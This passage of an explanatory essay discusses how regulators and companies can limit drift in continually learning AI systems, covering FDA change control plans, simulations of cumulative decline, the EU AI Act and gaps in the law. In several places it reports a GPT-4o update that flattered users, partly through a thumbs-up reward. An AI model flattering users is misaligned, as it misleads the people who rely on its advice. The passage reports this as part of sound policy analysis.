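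A company can address this by choosing its measure of distance more carefully. It can set separate limits for behaviours that matter, test with reasoning on and off, and leave harmless formatting unrestricted. It can also track internal activity, as the Oxford essay proposes, which may reveal changes earlier than the model's answers do. None of this helps with a behaviour nobody thought to measure, so a general limit is still useful as a backstop, provided it is loose enough to allow ordinary improvements.

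Finally, a cap can block repairs. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, notes that developers have to respond to new regulations, changing norms and newly discovered failures. The tested version may also have flaws. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was already too flattering, so a tight limit on changes from that version would have slowed the fix. Continual learning could also make repairs faster, because developers could retrain an agent soon after seeing it misbehave.

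One solution is to make some limits one-sided, such as by capping any rise in how often a model endorses false beliefs without capping a fall. A company could also let a repair exceed the general limit after a full round of tests, then measure future changes from the repaired version. Each such exception moves the reference point, however, so a company that grants one every month will have no effective limit on cumulative change. The company should keep the original version for comparison even after it stops measuring the limit from that version.

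### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether learning changes a model's goals or mainly its skills and habits. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a small, informal survey of safety researchers, found that eight of nine expected learning agents built on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to cause significant goal drift in the first such agents to transform the economy. People who expect goals to drift have reason to want a firm limit even on changes that look harmless, while those who don't can more easily rely on tests for particular faults.

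They also disagree about how much readable learning can achieve. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator whom the survey quotes, predicted in February 2026 that written skills and context would be plenty good enough. If he is right, a limit on changing weights would do little to reduce what models can achieve, and competitors would have little reason to avoid one. If Byrnes is right about the hardest research, a limit could greatly reduce what models can achieve, at least for the few that do such research. Researchers could narrow this disagreement by giving the same long job to agents that learn through notes, limited weight changes or unlimited weight changes, then comparing their work and behaviour with the original model's.

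## Rules that limit change after approval

The limits on total change that researchers proposed in 2026 are voluntary, but the law restricts how much a maker may change a medical device after a regulator authorises it. The regulator bases its authorisation on evidence about that particular device.

### Locked and adaptive medical devices

A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input until its maker deliberately replaces it. An adaptive algorithm changes while in use, for instance by retraining itself on scans from the hospital that bought it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically approved only locked algorithms. A 2019 FDA discussion paper explained that makers of AI software had to apply again for any change that would significantly affect performance, safety or effectiveness. Makers usually retrain a model to improve its performance, so the most worthwhile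 updates needed a new application.

The same paper proposed approving changes in advance, and Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts set out in the December 2024 edition:

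- A description of each planned change and how it should affect the device.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the tests control those risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any change that the plan lists and that passes the plan's tests. The maker doesn't have to apply again for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, supporting more cameras or scanners, and improving results for a subgroup of patients. A plan can't change what the device is for. The FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes.

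One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an alarm for intensive care patients who are becoming unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) stays within a set margin of the original device's. After retraining, the maker finds that the model can also predict an emergency before it begins. The plan doesn't list this ability, so the maker needs a new authorisation before advertising it. In another example, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to check it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, which also requires a new submission.

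The FDA is willing to consider plans for devices that update themselves automatically, and suggests that makers set boundaries on those updates. A plan should state how often updates will come and whether every device gets the same one. The FDA also asks whether the maker has criteria for rolling an update back. Its guidance sets no maximum frequency and no general limit on how far updates may take a device from the original. A maker breaks the law if it makes a significant change outside its plan without a new authorisation, and the FDA can seek to seize the device.

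### An authorised plan

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses lung scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease, before they resort to invasive tests. The FDA authorised it in 2024 and cleared a change plan for it in November 2025. According to the FDA's clearance documents (2025), Imvaria may change the model's architecture, train it on new data, and add inputs such as age, sex and breathing tests. The company must test each change against the prior version, using the statistical standards of the original authorisation.

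Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), whose team includes Imvaria's chief executive, report the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. The second version also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when those are missing. On the same 300 patients, sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The second version was right about three more of the 83 patients with the disease and three more of the 217 without it, too few to distinguish from chance. But the update only had to be shown to be no more than 10 percentage points worse, and it passed easily.

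If Imvaria measured that margin from each new version in turn, the losses could add up. They are limited because every version must also meet two fixed minimums from the original study, 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity. Testing each version on the same 300 patients is a weaker protection, because passing by luck becomes easier each time Imvaria reuses the set.

### Bio-creep

Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline in effectiveness that happens when each new treatment only has to be nearly as good as the last. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked whether automatic approval of software updates would cause the same decline. The risk is greater for software because a maker can propose a new version every month at little cost.

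They simulated a diagnostic device whose maker keeps proposing new versions. An update counted as acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one of them rose. They compared six approval policies and ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives sensitivity; the results for specificity were similar, except that the device in the last column started with a specificity of 69%.

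| Policy | Final sensitivity, proposals slowly getting worse | Final sensitivity, proposals improving and worsening in turn | Average sensitivity, model retrained on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Test against the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
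| Test against all approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| The same, with a budget that grows after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update made the device 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update was acceptable by itself. Testing against the latest approved version let through about nine of them, and the device lost around 7 points on each measure.

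The second simulation shows the risk of comparing new versions only with a fixed reference. The device started out poor and improved a great deal, and the maker then proposed versions that were worse than the current one but still better than the original. These versions passed a test against the original and were approved. A company that limits drift only by comparing new versions with the first one it tested could likewise lose most of its gains since then.

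The last two policies avoid both problems by comparing each proposal with every version approved so far. They also limit mistakes. A bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, and the first of these policies guarantees that

expected bad approvals in any window of W rounds ≤ α.

Feng and colleagues set W to 15 and α to 0.2. Testing a proposal uses part of α, which becomes available again when the proposal leaves the window. If 15 proposals share α equally, each has to pass at a significance level of about 0.013 instead of the usual 0.05. The other policy limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of proven improvements. A maker whose device keeps getting demonstrably better can therefore have more updates approved, but can't gain that allowance by switching back and forth between two equally good versions.

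The main drawback of these guarantees was delay. When the maker retrained its model on growing data, all the policies that allowed updates finished with a sensitivity of 95–96%. But the device's average sensitivity over the whole period was about 10 points lower under the error budgets than when every update was approved automatically, and 1.5 points lower than under the simple test against the latest version. When the maker proposed large improvements every round, the device scored 1.4 to 1.8 points lower under the budgets than under that simple test.

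The guarantee also depends on how long a window lasts. With monthly proposals, 15 rounds take more than a year. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, they take about three days, and the same guarantee would allow up to 23 bad approvals a year. A one-year window at that pace would divide the budget among about 1,750 proposals, so each test would need roughly three times as much data as an ordinary one. A popular product could probably collect that much data, but not for harms that take weeks to appear.

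The guarantees also assume a stable population of patients. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of old and new versions change over time, the error-budget policy approved versions that looked better only when tested. The device ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for one that was never updated. A follow-up study, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for policies that still work when the data shift. Systems trained on their users' reactions need such a policy most, since each update can change how people behave. Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approval of ordinary updates with a full review by human experts every couple of years.

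### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also lets providers plan changes in advance. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people for credit or form part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, data and human oversight.

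Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Their developers must remove or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. For instance, if hiring software scores graduates of one college too low, they may not be hired, and the software will then get no data on how they would have done in the job. The Act sets no numerical limit on how far a system may change.

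Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a modification. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the technical documentation.

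This resembles the FDA's plan, but the FDA itself reviews that plan. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, the provider carries out its own assessment, so the same company writes and approves the list of permitted changes. Regulators can inspect the documents later, which gives a careful company a reason to keep its list narrow, but a less careful one could write a very broad list and wait to see whether anyone objects.

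These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Under amendments the EU agreed in 2026, they start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives companies an incentive to avoid significant changes to an old system, even if those changes would make it safer.

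An ordinary chatbot or music recommender isn't high-risk under the Act, so none of these three provisions applies to it. The European Parliament wanted to add the recommenders of the largest social media platforms to the high-risk list, but the final law left them out.

Two other parts of the Act do apply to chatbots. Since February 2025 it has banned manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The second ban might not cover a model that learned to target gullible or lonely users, because neither trait is on that list.

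Since August 2025 the Act has also required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that the same company trains further still counts as the same model, so the duty continues after each update, but updates need no approval. The accompanying code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks and defines it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which fits an influence campaign much better than a chatbot that praises bad business plans.

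### Large platforms and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating recommenders. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Under Article 34, they must assess risks, such as those to elections, children and mental health, every year and before deploying any functionality likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

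The Commission has enforced this second duty. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, where the app rewarded users with points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok hadn't assessed the risks beforehand, including addiction. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August promised never to bring them back to the EU.

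A points scheme is a clear case because it is a new feature with a launch date. Routine retraining of a recommender adds no feature, and it would be hard to argue that any single update has a critical impact. Changing the recommender's goal from clicks to watch time might well count. The Act gives regulators some control over redesigns, but gradual change between redesigns would be covered only by the annual assessment.

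Chat assistants may come under the same rules. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. If the rules had covered ChatGPT in April 2025, OpenAI would probably still have released the flattering GPT-4o update without a special assessment, because it expected the change to be subtle.

### Aviation

Aviation regulators have so far limited themselves to systems that stop learning before they enter use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that are trained offline and then frozen. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The agency plans to gain experience with learned AI before it takes on learning AI.

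Aviation loses less by freezing its AI systems than other fields would. A network that recognises runways from a camera would gain little from daily updates, since runways rarely change, and one bad update across a fleet could kill hundreds of people. A music recommender loses much more by being frozen, and the worst it can do is recommend music the user dislikes. Aviation is a good model for the few AI systems that have both a stable task and catastrophic failures. It fits general assistants less well because their task is hardly stable, even though some of their uses are dangerous.

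### Gaps in the law for general assistants

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that much AI law treats a model as a finished product. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which is used as a rough measure of what they can do. If models can gain abilities while in use, the computing power used in their original training becomes a poorer guide to which ones need regulating. An audit done before release can become out of date for the same reason.

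Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer makes a model that doesn't discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through daily use. The agent caused the change but may be the least able to notice or prevent it. Rules for the developer's conduct before release wouldn't cover that change. Regulators could monitor each user's version, which would somewhat reduce privacy, or regulate how developers let models change.

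The second option seems better for today's chatbots and coding assistants. Companies such as OpenAI and Cursor still choose the rewards, train the weights and release every checkpoint, so they clearly control each update. The problem Wilf-Townsend describes will become more serious if people start training separate models on their own computers.

Newer laws fill some of these gaps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its computing threshold. It also requires developers to publish a report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. But the law doesn't define "substantially", and it mainly covers catastrophes, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people. Another California law, SB 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide.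 It doesn't require them to check whether an update has made a chatbot more flattering or harder to leave.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further in holding makers responsible. It covers products sold after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning. A maker can't avoid liability on the grounds that the defect came from a later update it controlled, and victims don't have to prove negligence. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. It therefore wouldn't compensate the insurance agent's clients, or someone who lost their savings on an idea that a chatbot had praised.

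None of these laws requires the maker of a general assistant to state in advance what its updates may change, or to compare each new version with a fixed older one. Medical device law usually doesn't cover these assistants, even though people ask them about their symptoms, because it depends on what the maker intends the product to do. Regulators may face pressure to change this. The FDA (2026) asked in August for comments on how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. An international forum of device regulators has also issued guidance on change control plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

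### Whether approval delays repairs

While a maker waits for permission to release a better version, its users keep using the worse one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber is a business lobby, but the concern is reasonable. In Feng's second simulation, the device that never changed ended with sensitivity about 10 points lower than the devices with careful approval policies.

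Much of this objection doesn't apply when a plan for changes is approved in advance. Imvaria had such a plan, so it didn't need another authorisation to add lung capacity to Fibresolve. Since 2017, FDA guidance has also let makers of many devices fix a security flaw, or return a device to its authorised specification, without a new submission. If chatbots had similar rules, OpenAI could still have withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o update as quickly as it did.

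The answer is less convincing when nobody foresaw the fault. To stop its models from mentioning goblins, OpenAI removed a reward and filtered its training data. Only a plan that permitted changes to rewards would have allowed that repair, but such a plan would also permit adding a reward for users' thumbs-up, which contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Under a plan that broad, the tests have to provide almost all the protection.

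Good tests are much easier to write for diagnostic software like Fibresolve than for a chatbot. Surgical tissue samples supported the diagnosis for about 95% of the patients in Fibresolve's study, so the company could count the software's mistakes. A chatbot company can similarly test for false beliefs about medicine or history, but it has no established answer to check against when the question is whether someone should leave their job.

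Most device makers haven't used the option yet. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts change plans for only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. The final guidance didn't appear until that December, so the share may have risen since. A maker that expects to update its device once every few years may also find it easier to apply again than to write a plan. A company that updates its model every five hours couldn't apply for each update, so it would benefit much more from a plan.
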